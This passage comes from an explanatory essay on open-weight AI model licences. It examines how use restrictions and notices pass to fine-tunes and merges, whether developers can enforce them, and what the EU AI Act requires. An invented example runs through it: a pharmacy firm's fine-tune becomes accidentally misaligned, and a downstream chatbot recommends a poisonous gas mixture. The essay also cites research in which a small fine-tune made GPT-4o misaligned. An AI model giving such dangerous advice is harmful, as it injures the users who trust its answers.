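Meta's clause requires the least: a copy of the licence, the "Built with Llama" label and a name that begins with "Llama". A product that contains the model also needs the copy and the label, and a published model trained on Llama's outputs needs the name. The fine-tuner doesn't have to write the use restrictions into its own agreements. Meta relies on a sentence near the top of the licence, under which anyone who uses or distributes "any portion or element" of the Llama materials agrees to the whole document. This seems intended to create a contract between Meta and every recipient, however distant.

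This design has two weak points. The copy of the licence links to the acceptable use policy but doesn't include its text, so a hobbyist has to follow the link to find out what Meta forbids. The licence also applies the policy to use of "the Llama Materials", a term that doesn't expressly include fine-tunes, and the hobbyist has downloaded only the firm's fine-tune. Meta could answer that a fine-tune consists of Llama's parameters with small changes, so anyone who runs it is using a portion of Llama. That is probably right for most fine-tunes, but a clearer definition would have avoided the argument.

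The BigScience licence from the RAIL Initiative does avoid it, because its restrictions expressly cover derivatives. Google's terms for the Gemma models before Gemma 4 avoid it too. Both documents build a chain of separate agreements, using almost the same sentence. Whoever shares the model or a derivative must include the use restrictions as an "enforceable provision" in any agreement that governs it, and must tell recipients that the restrictions apply. Fine-tuners may otherwise set their own terms for their versions, though Google requires that these not conflict with its own.

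BigCode's version of OpenRAIL is more flexible. It allows similar terms that serve the same purpose, so a company can fit the restrictions into its existing customer contract. But the wording can change with each new agreement. By the third, a restriction may have gained or lost an exception, and nobody is responsible for comparing it with the original.

| When someone shares a derivative | Llama 4 | Gemma before Gemma 4 | BigScience OpenRAIL-M |
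|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the licence | required | required | required |
| Use restrictions in the sharer's own agreement | not required | required | required |
| Separate notice that restrictions apply | not required | required | required |
| Notice on modified files | not required | required | required |
| Sign of where the model came from | "Built with Llama" and a name beginning with "Llama" | a notice file that mentions Gemma | existing copyright and attribution notices |
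| Binding the users of a hosted chatbot | not required | required | required |

The last row follows from Google's and BigScience's definitions of distribution, which include offering a model over the internet. Both also treat a model as a derivative if someone trained it on another model's outputs to perform similarly. If a rival trained a small model to imitate the company's chatbot, the use restrictions would apply to that model under either licence. Under Meta's licence, only the naming requirement would clearly apply.

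### Who can enforce an "enforceable provision"?

The lawyer Kyle Mitchell, in *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary*, objects that the OpenRAIL text never specifies who should be able to enforce the restrictions. The licence requires "You", the person sharing the model, to include them as an enforceable provision. This could mean that the sharer must be able to enforce them, or only that the sharer must put them in the agreement, which would leave enforcement to the general law. In that case the parties to the agreement could sue for breach of contract, and the owner of the rights in the model could sue for infringement. For a derivative, the owner might be the original developer or the fine-tuner, depending on who contributed what.

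Mitchell imagines that BigScience releases a model, another developer improves it, and someone uses the improved version to harass Mitchell online. Mitchell could not tell from the text whether the victim could sue the harasser for breaking the use restrictions, whether BigScience could, whether the second developer had to, or whether BigScience could sue that developer if it did nothing.

The victim's position might depend on whether a court saw Mitchell as an intended third-party beneficiary, meaning someone who can enforce a contract without being a party to it because the contract was meant to benefit them. The Software Freedom Conservancy, a free-software charity, raised a similar question when it sued the television maker Vizio. The charity had not written the software in Vizio's televisions, but it had bought some of them and argued that they should have come with source code under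 the GNU General Public License (GPL).

A later sentence in the licence obliges sharers to "require" their users "to comply" with the restrictions. Mitchell would have added the word "agree", which lawyers recognise as a sign of a contract. It is also unclear whether requiring compliance means warning people who break the rules, threatening to sue them or actually suing them.

The same doubts apply to Gemma, since Google's terms contain the same phrase. These doubts matter less for accidental misalignment than for harassment, because an accident probably breaks none of the use restrictions, so nobody would have a breach to enforce against.

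Mitchell's sketch of a stronger licence is more useful for accidents. Such a licence could oblige developers to enforce the restrictions against the people they supply, let the original contributors intervene indirectly, and give people harmed by a violation a right to enforce the terms themselves. It could also require developers to report suspected violations upstream. A drafter could extend this reporting duty to faults, and require reports downstream as well. After receiving the hospital's report, the firm would have to tell Meta and anyone it knew had built on its model. The Llama, Gemma and BigScience licences contain no such duty, and they don't require a fine-tuner to keep track of who has built on its model.

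### From the firm to the chatbot's user

Suppose that the firm built on Llama 4 and that everybody in the invented example follows Meta's terms exactly.

The hobbyist finds a model whose name starts with "Llama", with a "Built with Llama" label and a copy of the licence. They can learn who made the original model and, by following the link in the licence, which uses Meta forbids. Meta's terms don't entitle them to see the medical answers the firm bought, or to know how long the firm trained the model on them or whether anyone tested the result.

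The company then receives the same documents from the hobbyist with the merged model. Meta's terms do not require the hobbyist to mention the firm, because the name, the label and the notice all credit Meta. The company can therefore trace its chatbot back to Meta, whose model behaved acceptably, but not to the firm, where the misalignment began. The BigScience licence is slightly better here because people who share a model under it must keep the existing copyright and attribution notices. If the firm had added a notice with its name, that name would stay with the model.

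Hugging Face offers a voluntary substitute, a tag that a fine-tuner can add to a model's page to link it to its parent (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, 2025). But *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) reports that more than 60% of the models on the site lacked information about where they came from. The same paper proposes a way to reconstruct family trees by comparing the models' weights, which could help an investigator when records are missing. This would show that the chatbot descends from the firm's model, but not what was wrong with the firm's data.

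Even if the firm wrote a warning, later model cards might not include it. Laufer and colleagues compared the cards of parent models and their derivatives, and found that a parent's card was on average about twice as long as its child's, a difference of roughly 5,000 characters. About 30% of derivatives had cards containing a phrase such as "automatically generated". If the firm had put a sentence about untested medical data in its card, software that wrote the hobbyist's card from a template could easily have left it out. BigCode's rule about keeping documentation would forbid this, but Meta's licence has no equivalent.

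The person with the stained bath sees the words "Built with Llama" somewhere on the company's website. Under Google's or BigScience's terms, the company would instead have to bind that person to the use restrictions. The user would promise not to harass anyone with the chatbot, but would still not learn that it might recommend a poisonous mixture. The clauses were written to stop recipients from causing harm, but in an accident the recipients may be the ones harmed.

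Meta's acceptable use policy requires everyone who accepts the licence, including the hobbyist and the company, to tell end users about known dangers. But neither knows of any dangers to disclose, because the licence imposes this duty without providing the information needed to carry it out.

### What happens in a merge?

The hobbyist's model combines two others, which may come with different terms. Merging generally works only between models with the same internal structure, so the two often derive from the same original, in which case Meta's terms should cover both. The terms can still differ, because each fine-tuner may have added some or put the wrong licence on the model's page.

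If the small-talk model's page lists Apache 2.0, the hobbyist must keep its notices as well as supply Meta's licence. Nobody can separate the Apache-licensed part from the merged parameters, so in practice Meta's restrictions cover the whole model. If the small-talk model also came from Llama, the Apache label was probably wrong.

When two models are merged, the restrictions on both apply to the result. Suppose the maker of the small-talk model had released it under the BigScience licence, which forbids all medical advice. The hobbyist would have to pass on both lists of restrictions, and nobody could lawfully use the merged model to give medical advice, even though the firm had trained its model to answer questions about medicines.

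Some licences cannot be combined. The GPL forbids anyone who passes a work on from adding further restrictions, while Google's older Gemma terms require them to add some, so nobody could lawfully publish a merge of a GPL model and a Gemma derivative. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) examined whether licence conflicts between datasets and the models trained on them could be resolved. In 14.2% of the conflicts they found, choosing a different licence for the model would not have helped. They did not measure merges, where the problem could be more or less common.

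All these rules govern what people may do with the merged model. The company can't learn from them whether the misalignment carried over in the merge, and it can't learn that by testing either parent model.

### How often do the terms get lost?

Jewitt and colleagues traced licences from models on Hugging Face to the applications that use them. From about 1.6 million models, they selected some 9,100 with more than 20 likes. They then searched GitHub, the main site for sharing software, for Python programs that load one of these models, and checked that each program runs the model and doesn't just mention it in a comment. This left about 136,000 code repositories. A scanning tool identified the licences in each one.

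Licences written specially for machine learning include some that restrict use. When a model had a licence of this type, only 0.4% of the applications linked to it kept one. Overall, 35.5% of about 362,000 links between a model and an application involved a licence conflict. In 85% of the conflicts, the model had a machine-learning licence and the application had a permissive one.

The 35.5% depends heavily on what counts as a conflict. Jewitt and colleagues assumed that an application must include the terms of a machine-learning licence even if its own code has a different one. When they applied the European Commission's compatibility rules, which were not designed for such licences, the rate fell to 3.2%. Many of these applications probably don't contain a model, only code that downloads one from Hugging Face when run. A developer can put that code under the MIT licence without claiming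 to change the model's terms, and the person who runs it can still read those terms on the model's page. The 35.5% is therefore a poor estimate of how many developers broke a licence, but a better guide to how often someone who reads only the application's licence would miss the model's restrictions.

Licence changes from one model to the next are closer to what happens between the firm and the hobbyist. Laufer and colleagues collected data on 1.86 million Hugging Face models and found 320,065 cases in which they could compare a parent model's licence label with its child's. The label had changed in 15% of them, or about 48,000. Most changes were from Gemma, Llama and some OpenRAIL licences to permissive licences or to licences like the GPL, which require derivatives to stay under the same terms. Fine-tuners who replaced the Gemma label most often used Apache 2.0 or MIT. Laufer and colleagues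 suggest that developers feel more pressure to be open than fear of being sued.

A fine-tuner could change a model's licence label without breaching Google's terms. Each model has room for only one label, and Google let fine-tuners choose other terms for their versions as long as they included the restrictions. But a hobbyist who sees "Apache 2.0" has no reason to look for restrictions. Even if the label is unchanged, the fine-tuner may not have supplied a copy of the licence.

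The original licence label is less likely to remain with each step in a chain of derivatives. If every step had the same 15% chance of changing the label, the original would remain after two steps 72% of the time and after three steps 61% of the time. The real percentages for Llama and Gemma derivatives could well be lower, since most of the changes were away from licences like theirs.

Terms other than use restrictions disappear too. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, examined 4,077 models labelled with a permissive licence (MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD). These licences require little beyond including the licence text and keeping the copyright notice. But 95.8% of the models lacked the full text, and only 3.2% had both the text and a copyright notice. Of the applications that used a model with both, only 5.75% kept the model's notice.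 Some of those applications may only download the model, which would excuse them but wouldn't explain why the models' own pages lacked the text. Developers on GitHub did much better with their own code, with 74.2% of the applications in the sample including both the licence text and a copyright notice.

This makes it unlikely that fine-tuners drop Llama's or Gemma's terms mainly because they object to the restrictions. Many people who publish models choose a licence label from a menu and never attach the legal files, even when following the licence would be no burden. A clause requiring the same people to pass on test results and warnings would probably often fail for the same reason. A hosting site could pass on warnings more reliably by copying a parent model's warnings onto the page of every derivative linked to it, but this would work only where the fine-tuner had named the parent.

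### How many models have use restrictions?

The pass-through clauses matter only for models whose licences contain them. The 12.1% that McDuff and colleagues reported in 2025 comes to about 79,000 models labelled with a licence that restricts use, less than 5% of the 1.7 million models then on Hugging Face. Open-source licences, such as MIT, Apache 2.0 and the GPL, made up 61.5%. Both percentages must be shares of only the models that stated a licence, about 650,000, since 61.5% of 1.7 million would be more than a million.

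More than a million models had no stated licence. Some of them must be derivatives of Llama, Gemma or other restricted models, so the count of labels misses an unknown number of models that should be subject to use restrictions.

The 2025 audit by Jewitt and colleagues put 19.0% of about 605,000 labelled models in its machine-learning category and 62.8% in its permissive one. The two studies agree fairly well on permissive licences, and the gap between 12.1% and 19.0% probably comes from how they sorted the other licences. Both figures are below the roughly 25% that McDuff and colleagues reported for January 2024. If the counts are comparable, the share of models with restricted licences was falling by 2025, even if their number was still growing.

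Developers had been both adding and dropping use restrictions. McDuff and colleagues describe how the makers of Stable Diffusion moved from a licence with use restrictions to an open-source one and back. The Chinese company DeepSeek put use restrictions on its V3 model but released the later R1 under the MIT licence. McDuff and colleagues attribute these changes to uncertainty about clauses that nobody had standardised or tested in court.

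### The move to permissive licences in 2026

Google and Meta, the largest developers of restricted models, moved further towards permissive licensing in 2026 by releasing Gemma 4 and Muse Glimmer under Apache 2.0. On 10 August, the day Muse Glimmer came out, Hugging Face published worked examples of how to fine-tune the 30-billion-parameter model. NVIDIA had meanwhile removed most of the conditions from its newer licences.

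Meta released its larger model, Muse Spark Open, on 15 October under different terms, the new Muse Model License. The model has 816 billion parameters. *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (Meta, 2026) describes the licence as having "limited commercial terms" that let many developers use the model for free. The announcement doesn't mention forbidden uses or an acceptable use policy, so it is unclear whether the licence also restricts uses, as the Llama licences do. Meta gave the model extra safety training because it was publishing the weights, but it also invites developers to fine-tune the model, which can weaken that training whatever the licence says.

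The change to Apache 2.0 matters less for accidental misalignment than it seems to. Anyone who shares a derivative of Gemma 4 or Muse Glimmer must still supply the licence, keep the notices and mark the files they changed, so the next recipient at least learns that somebody has modified the model. The use restrictions are gone, but they probably didn't cover accidents. The main loss is the duty in Meta's acceptable use policy to tell end users about known dangers. A fine-tuner who discovers that a Muse Glimmer derivative is misaligned has no such duty under Apache 2.0.

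A permissive licence also lets anyone who redistributes a model add terms. NVIDIA distributes Muse Glimmer too. Its *Muse Glimmer* page notes that the base model is under Apache 2.0 but puts use of the model under NVIDIA's own Open Model Agreement, which includes an indemnity. A fine-tuner who gets the model from NVIDIA may therefore have to cover NVIDIA's losses if someone sues over a derivative, an obligation that doesn't apply to those who download the same model from Hugging Face.

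The new licences don't replace the old ones on models already released. Google's earlier terms still apply to the earlier Gemma models, which they list by name. Meta still publishes the Llama 3.2 licence, with its acceptable use policy, on its developer site. Somebody who fine-tunes Llama 3.2 today takes on the same restrictions and notices as in 2024, and should pass them on to anyone who builds on the result.

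## Can the original developer enforce the terms against an accident?

The original developer probably cannot enforce its terms in court against someone whose fine-tune becomes misaligned by accident. It would have to notice a breach, prove it, have a legal claim and obtain a remedy that makes someone safer. All of this is difficult once strangers hold copies of the weights, and the fine-tuner may not have broken any term. The developer will usually achieve more by writing to the fine-tuner or the hosting site than by suing.

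### A deliberate breach

The best-known test of Meta's terms involved a deliberate use of Llama rather than an accident. In November 2024, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some at institutions under the army's Academy of Military Science, had fine-tuned an early 13-billion-parameter Llama model for military use. They had described the result, ChatBIT, in a paper that June. Meta's acceptable use policy forbids military uses, and the company told Reuters that any use of its models by the Chinese army was unauthorised.

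This breach would have been easy to prove, because the researchers had named the model they used, but Meta does not appear to have sued. A lawsuit would hardly have helped, because a Californian court has no practical way to make a Chinese military institute delete a file, and Meta can't delete it remotely. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes the enforceability of licence terms for open-weight models as "often limited", and treats access to the weights as a more pressing concern than legal restrictions.

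The pharmacy firm is a much easier target than the Chinese researchers, whose clear breach Meta had no way to act on. The firm has an address, customers and a reputation to protect, and it would probably obey a court order. But Meta would find it harder to learn that anything had gone wrong, and even if it did, the firm might not have breached the terms.

### Noticing and proving an accident

McDuff and colleagues call the tools for tracking whether people follow use restrictions "severely lacking". Open-source projects look for licence violations with automatic code scanners, manual reviews and community reports. A scanner can find licensed code in a program, but it is much worse at showing how people use the program. Two newer methods, fingerprinting and watermarking, may eventually help to show where a model or a text came from, though neither detects misalignment. Fingerprinting identifies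 a model by distinctive features of its weights or answers, and watermarking hides a detectable pattern in its output.

Some breaches are visible from outside. According to Recording Law's *AI Model Licensing*, Rakuten launched a product built on the Chinese model DeepSeek V3 in March 2026 after deleting the original licence file. Anyone who compares the files can see that the licence is missing. But a dangerous answer in a private chat leaves no public trace unless the user complains.

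Suppose the hospital in the invented example complains to Meta because the chatbot's website says "Built with Llama". Meta would have to trace the model from the company to the hobbyist and then to the firm. If both derivatives are still on Hugging Face, Meta can put the same questions to the original Llama, the firm's model and the merged model, and see which one first gives bad answers. This test would be easy to run and would give fairly convincing evidence that the firm's training caused the misalignment. If the firm had kept its weights private and only sold access, Meta could question the model but not examine its weights.

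Even if Meta proves that the model is misaligned, it must still prove that the firm breached the terms. The firm's strongest defence is that it didn't know about the misalignment. Evidence that it did know, such as an email from a worried pharmacist, would be inside the firm, and Meta could normally demand that evidence only after starting a lawsuit.

The firm's public documentation is unlikely to show what it knew or checked. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Many of the safety sections in the model cards warned in general terms that a model might produce harmful content, without describing how anyone had tested it or what had gone wrong. Chae and colleagues also conclude that the original developers of open-weight models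 often have no practical way to monitor, detect or remedy what people do with them.

### Does the developer own the weights?

Even with good evidence, Meta would need a legal right to enforce the terms. The main candidates are copyright and contract. Peter Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, argue in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2025) that both are weak.

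Henderson and Lemley's argument about copyright starts from the rule that a protected work needs a human author. The US Copyright Office has refused to register most pictures made by prompting an AI model. In its view, a person who writes a prompt is like a client who describes a picture to an artist but leaves the artist to decide how to make it. Henderson and Lemley think the same reasoning applies to training, because developers choose the data and the method, but nobody chooses the billions of numbers, called weights, that training produces. US copyright also excludes procedures and methods of operation, and weights are in effect a procedure for turning an input into an output.

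Copyright protects compiled software, which also consists of numbers that nobody wrote by hand. Henderson and Lemley distinguish it from weights because a compiler translates code that a programmer wrote, whereas weights have no human-written original. They also consider whether a developer might own the training data or the software that runs the model. Other people own most of the data, and automated filters do much of the selecting. Copyright probably protects the software, but users can easily run the weights with different software.

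Sousa e Silva (2024), in *Are AI models' weights protected databases?*, a post on Wolters Kluwer's copyright blog, considers the case for copyright in model weights. Copyright protects compiled code even though humans can't read it, and the people who direct the training may have enough control to count as authors. Sousa e Silva concedes that their authorship is debatable, because they often can't predict the result, and finds the functional nature of weights a harder obstacle. EU law might offer another route through its separate right protecting investment in databases. The United States has no such right, and American law governs the Llama and Gemma licences.

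No court has settled the question. The recent European rulings on weights concern whether a model contains copies of the works it was trained on. The Decoder's *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright* reports that the High Court in London rejected a claim by Getty Images, holding that a model's weights contained learned patterns and no copies of Getty's pictures. Within days, a court in Munich held that a model that had memorised song lyrics did contain copies of them. The London case was on appeal in February 2026, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *World Map Copyright Cases* (2026). Reed Smith's *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany* explains that the Munich court took the same view of memorised music again in July.

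These rulings do not decide who owns the weights, but they affect one argument a developer could make. The developer could write a text, train a model to memorise it, then claim copyright in the stored copy. Henderson and Lemley doubt that any developer would try this, because it would support copyright holders who are suing developers for storing their works. The Munich rulings make the argument riskier still.

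### Who agreed to the contract?

Without copyright, the developer has to rely on contract, which, unlike copyright, binds only the people who agreed to it. Henderson and Lemley explain that American courts generally enforce "clickwrap" terms, which a person accepts by clicking a button. "Browsewrap" terms, which a website simply posts, are much weaker. In *Chabolla v. ClassPass* (2025), the federal appeals court for the western states placed a third kind between the two, where a page mentions the terms near a button without asking the user to accept them.

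Anyone who downloads Llama from Meta's official page must click to accept the licence, so the pharmacy firm has a contract with Meta. The hobbyist downloaded the firm's model from the firm's own page and may never have clicked to accept anything. Meta could rely on the copy of the licence that came with the model, but fine-tuners often leave that file out, and it only links to the acceptable use policy without including the text. Chae and colleagues note that US courts have been sceptical of hyperlinked terms that a user had no real notice of.

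This objection is serious for misuse in general, because a fraudster can download a copy from someone other than Meta. It is less serious for the invented accident, because the firm whose training caused the misalignment also clicked to accept Meta's terms. It would matter if the hobbyist's training had caused the problem.

#### Can federal law override the contract?

A contract may be unenforceable even if someone accepted it. Under a doctrine called preemption, state law, including contract law, can't create the equivalent of a copyright where Congress has chosen not to grant one. Some courts rarely apply this doctrine to contracts, while others ask whether the contract adds something that copyright doesn't already cover. In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), a federal judge in California rejected X's attempt to use its terms to stop a company from collecting public posts. X didn't own the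 posts, and the judge held that its claims would have given it a kind of private copyright over them.

Henderson and Lemley expect terms that forbid training competing models to be most at risk of preemption. Restrictions on harmful uses have a better chance of surviving it, because they protect safety or privacy and have less to do with copying. *Shadow Derivatives*, an essay in the *Texas Law Review*'s online edition, also accepts that contracts can work where copyright fails. It notes that a court can enforce an agreement about access and use without deciding whether anyone owns what a model has learned. The essay is mainly about hosted services, but this point applies here too. It recommends that judges look more closely at such agreements when the agreements replace property rights that the law has refused to recognise.

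Developers have passed up good opportunities to test these theories. Henderson and Lemley found that no developer had sought money or a court order for a breach of such terms, although people had used Stable Diffusion to make sexual images of others without their consent, which its licence forbids. Henderson and Lemley suggest one reason is that developers train their own models on text from websites whose terms may forbid it, so a developer that wins a case about its terms could strengthen the websites' claims against it. The cost of suing doesn't fully explain the lack of cases, since some of the developers are among the largest companies in the world.

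The closest thing to enforcement since then is a legal notice Meta sent in 2026 to Heretic, a small open-source project that works with models on people's own computers, according to AI Productivity's *Meta Sends Legal Notice to Heretic, an Open-Source LLM Project*. The full legal claims are not public. The notice shows that Meta is willing to threaten a small project, but not that a court would side with Meta.

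### Condition or promise?

If a court did find copyright in the weights, the result would depend on whether the licence words its restrictions as conditions or promises. A condition limits what the licence permits, so a person who breaks it is copying without permission, which infringes copyright. A person who breaks a promise may owe compensation for breach of contract, but keeps the right to use the work until the owner ends the licence.

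Two American appeal rulings show the difference. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a company had copied parts of a free program for controlling model railways and left out the credits that the licence required. The licence allowed copying "provided that" users kept to its terms. The court held that these words created conditions, so the program's owner could sue for copyright infringement even though the program was free. Henderson and Lemley cite this case to explain what makes open-source licences enforceable. If a model's weights have no copyright, its developer could not bring such a claim, because copying them would not require a copyright licence.

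In *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), a company sold software that played the online game *World of Warcraft* automatically, which the game's terms forbade. The court treated the ban as a promise rather than a condition of the licence, so players who used the software broke a contract but didn't infringe copyright. It added that breaking even a condition infringes copyright only if the breach involves one of the owner's exclusive rights, such as copying, altering or distributing the work, and cheating at a game involves none of these.

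AI2's (2024) licence for low-risk releases has the clearest conditional wording of the model licences, because AI2 grants the whole licence "Subject to Your compliance" with the agreement. Google lets people copy and distribute the earlier Gemma models if they meet a list of "conditions", which includes passing on the use restrictions. The restrictions are in a separate clause that begins "You must not", although Google also permits use "only in accordance with" the agreement. In its OpenRAIL licence, BigScience similarly calls the sharing rules conditions and states the use restrictions separately. Under Meta's Llama licence, the licensee's use "must" follow the acceptable use policy. That wording sounds more like a promise, and the court in *MDY* preferred to read ambiguous terms as promises.

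Better wording would not remove the other obstacle from *MDY*. A person who harasses someone with a chatbot isn't infringing copyright by doing so, any more than a player who cheats at a game is. A duty to test a derivative before sharing it is different because it governs distribution, which copyright covers. If a licence let people distribute a derivative "provided that" they had tested it, a firm that skipped the test would be distributing without permission. The original developer would then have a better copyright claim over an accident than any use restriction gives it, assuming that copyright protects the weights.

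Under contract law alone, the usual remedy is compensation for the developer's loss. Meta gave the model away and someone else breathed the gas, so Meta may have lost very little apart from damage to its reputation, which is hard to value. AI2 anticipated this difficulty. Its licensees acknowledge that money may not measure the harm, and that if they seriously breach a use restriction and fail to fix the breach, AI2 may ask a court to stop it. A judge could refuse, and the clause doesn't help against a firm that has broken no use restriction.

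### What happens when a licence ends?

A developer can declare a licence over without going to court. It can choose whether to revoke the licence unless a statute requires it to, and the consequences differ among the four licences below.

| | Llama | Gemma before Gemma 4 | BigScience OpenRAIL-M | AI2 low-risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can the developer end the licence after a breach? | yes | yes | the grant is "irrevocable" | yes, after a serious breach |
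| Time to fix the breach first | none | none | not applicable | 30 days |
| What the licensee must delete or stop using | the Llama materials | Gemma and all derivatives | not specified | AI2's release, and derivatives that violate the use restrictions |
| Reserved right to restrict use remotely | no | yes | yes | yes, after ending the licence over a use restriction |

If Meta ends the licence, the pharmacy firm must delete the Llama materials, but it still owns its fine-tuned model. Running that model probably counts as using Llama, so the firm would have to stop. Some fine-tuners train an adapter, a small separate file that adjusts the original model. The firm could keep an adapter that it owned, but would have no licensed copy of Llama to use it with. Google's terms avoid this uncertainty by requiring the licensee to delete derivatives too.

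Google's rule covers only copies in the licensee's "possession or control", which leaves out the hobbyist's merged model.

BigScience's grant is "irrevocable" but subject to the licence's terms, so a person who breaks a true condition acts outside the permission even though the licence continues. The permission covers them again once they comply. This would suit an innocent fine-tuner, who could correct a mistake without losing the model. If the restrictions are only promises, however, BigScience can sue for breach but can't take the model away. The distinction between conditions and promises therefore matters more under this licence than under Meta's or Google's.

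AI2's 30 days would give the pharmacy firm enough time to retrain its model or withdraw it. But if AI2 did end the licence, the firm's duties would be a poor fit for an accident. The firm would have to delete AI2's original model, which was behaving well. The list of what it must stop using includes only derivatives that violate the use restrictions, so it leaves out a misaligned model that violates none of them.

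Two of AI2's other powers could be more useful. When the licence ends, the licensee must give AI2 any information it requests about derivatives, which could help to trace copies. AI2 may also publish a notice that someone has violated the use restrictions, but only after ending the licence for that reason. The notice would accuse the firm of a violation, when the public needs to know what is wrong with the model. AI2 doesn't need a clause to publish an accurate warning. None of the four licences requires a fine-tuner who loses the licence to warn people who have already downloaded the model, although a warning would protect them.

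### Can the developer switch a model off or recall it?

Google reserves the right to restrict "remotely or otherwise" any use of Gemma that it reasonably believes violates the terms. It can do this for copies it hosts itself by closing the customer's account. It has no means of restricting other copies, because downloaded weights work without any connection to Google.

A developer could try to make its terms enforceable by releasing its model with software that requires approval from the developer's server before each use. Users could get round this by running the weights with a different program, which is also how Henderson and Lemley think they could get round copyright in the software. A determined user would do so at once, but an innocent company might leave the software in place, so this check would work better after accidents than against misuse. It would also let the developer disable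 harmless products and possibly watch how people use them, and many people choose open weights to avoid that kind of dependence.

The BigScience licence requires users to make reasonable efforts to use the latest version of a model, which is closer to a recall. The RAIL Initiative explains that the drafters had critical failures in mind. Some people in the AI community objected that the clause could oblige them to pay for every update, even one that made the model worse. A later version of the licence, OpenRAIL++-M, dropped the clause.

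An update to the original model would not repair a derivative, so the duty is more useful if the fine-tuner publishes the repair. If the pharmacy firm had built on BLOOM, it could have become a licensor too by releasing its derivative under the same licence text. The hobbyist would then arguably have to make reasonable efforts to switch to the firm's repaired model and redo the merge, and the company would have to switch to the new merge. A recall would then have some legal basis at each step. But the licence contains no duty to report faults, so people may never learn that a replacement exists.

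A narrower clause could meet the objection about constant updates by applying only when a licensor announces a specific safety fault. Recipients would have a fixed time to install the repair or stop using the model, and anyone who had shared a derivative would have to pass on the announcement. Some recipients would ignore it, but a company that runs a public chatbot has good reason to read about a safety fault involving poisonous gas.

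### Letters and hosting sites

The RAIL Initiative advises developers to write to the fine-tuner first and then to the hosting site, and regards litigation as the exception. Outsiders who find a violation can report it to the site themselves, so the hospital wouldn't have to wait for Meta.

A hosting site can act within hours, without a judge, but the developer's grounds for the request matter. If the developer sends a copyright complaint, it claims a right that may not exist. If it reports a breach of contract, the site has to decide whether there was a breach, and an innocent fine-tuner may not have committed one. The site's own rules are a better basis if they cover dangerous models as well as illegal ones. Chae and colleagues propose that sites remove, hide or restrict models repeatedly linked to documented misuse. Such a rule would miss the pharmacy firm's model, which nobody misused,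 unless it also covered documented harm.

Complete removal may also be the wrong response to an accident. If the hobbyist returns to the firm's page and finds it gone, they learn only that the firm no longer offers the model. The site could instead block the download and leave a notice that describes the bad answers and links to the repaired version. People who already have a copy would then have a reason to replace it.

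The firm might well cooperate even if its lawyer doubted that the licence was enforceable. Henderson and Lemley point out that companies may follow a doubtful term to avoid a long lawsuit, even one they would probably win. *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* (Newman and Sawicki, 2026) cites earlier research in which terms continued to influence people after the law had made them void. The firm also has its own reasons to act, since its customers are pharmacies and the model gives dangerous advice. A letter from Meta that included a few of the worst answers would probably persuade it without mentioning the licence.

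The same fear of lawsuits can make accidents harder to discover. Henderson and Lemley note that Meta's ban on intentionally removing safety measures makes no exception for good-faith research. They warn that such terms discourage careful researchers while doing little to stop people who mean harm. Independent researchers are among those most likely to notice that a popular derivative has become misaligned. A developer that wants to hear about such cases could promise not to use the licence against anyone who tests a model in good faith and reports what they find.

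## Does the law impose duties that the licences leave out?

The law imposes some duties that the licences leave out. Most model licences don't require a fine-tuner to test a derivative, and none requires anyone to compensate a stranger whom the derivative injures. Statutes and negligence law fill part of this gap. Breaking the law can also breach the licence, because most licences with use restrictions forbid unlawful use. BigCode's item (a) forbids use "in any way" that violates a law, and BigCode counts fine-tuning as use. If a statute required the pharmacy firm to test its model, skipping the test would also breach the licence, whatever the firm intended.

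The link is weaker for negligence, which is a failure to take reasonable care. A careless firm may owe compensation, but people don't usually describe carelessness as violating a law, and a court might resolve that doubt against whoever wrote the licence. Apache 2.0 has no such clause, but the law still applies to people who fine-tune Apache-licensed models.

### When does the EU AI Act treat a fine-tuner as a provider?

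The EU's AI Act puts most of its duties on the "provider", meaning whoever develops a model or system and places it on the market under their own name. The Act has one set of rules for general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks, and another for AI systems, the products that people build around models. The European Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose if it can generate language and its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations. Even the smallest Llama 3.1 model exceeds that threshold.

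The Act doesn't specify when someone who modifies such a model becomes the provider of the result. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a fine-tuner becomes a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (the large-scale risk that comes with the most advanced models). The Commission's indicator is whether the modification used more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

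The pharmacy firm's fine-tuning falls far below this threshold. For a given model, the computation used in training is roughly proportional to the amount of text. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens, so the threshold is about 5 trillion. If the firm trained three times on 5,000 answers of 500 tokens each, it used 7.5 million tokens, or about one part in 670,000 of the threshold. The European Commission concedes that few modifications currently qualify, and its *General FAQ* presents this as deliberate, since it lets most developers build on existing models without a heavy burden.

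The share of computation is a poor guide to how a model behaves. Wang and colleagues misaligned GPT-4o with a few thousand wrong answers. The threshold is only an indicator, and *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) notes that the assessment is case by case, so a small fine-tune could in principle count. But generality and capabilities concern what a model can do, whereas misalignment changes what it tends to do. A small fine-tune that turned one of the largest models hostile might qualify as a change in systemic risk, but the firm's model probably wouldn't.

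Even if the firm became a provider, its duties would cover only the modification. It would have to document the change, adopt a copyright policy for the new data and publish a summary of that data. The summary would at least show the hobbyist that the firm had trained on medical answers. Only providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate their models for such risks and report serious incidents.

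The Commission has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026. According to CADE Project's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the Commission's AI Office prefers to start with technical discussions and keeps its formal powers for cases where those discussions fail.

### Do use restrictions cost a developer the open-source exemption?

A developer that releases a general-purpose model under a free and open-source licence doesn't have to write technical documentation for the authorities or for companies that build on the model. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk or models that the developer charges for.

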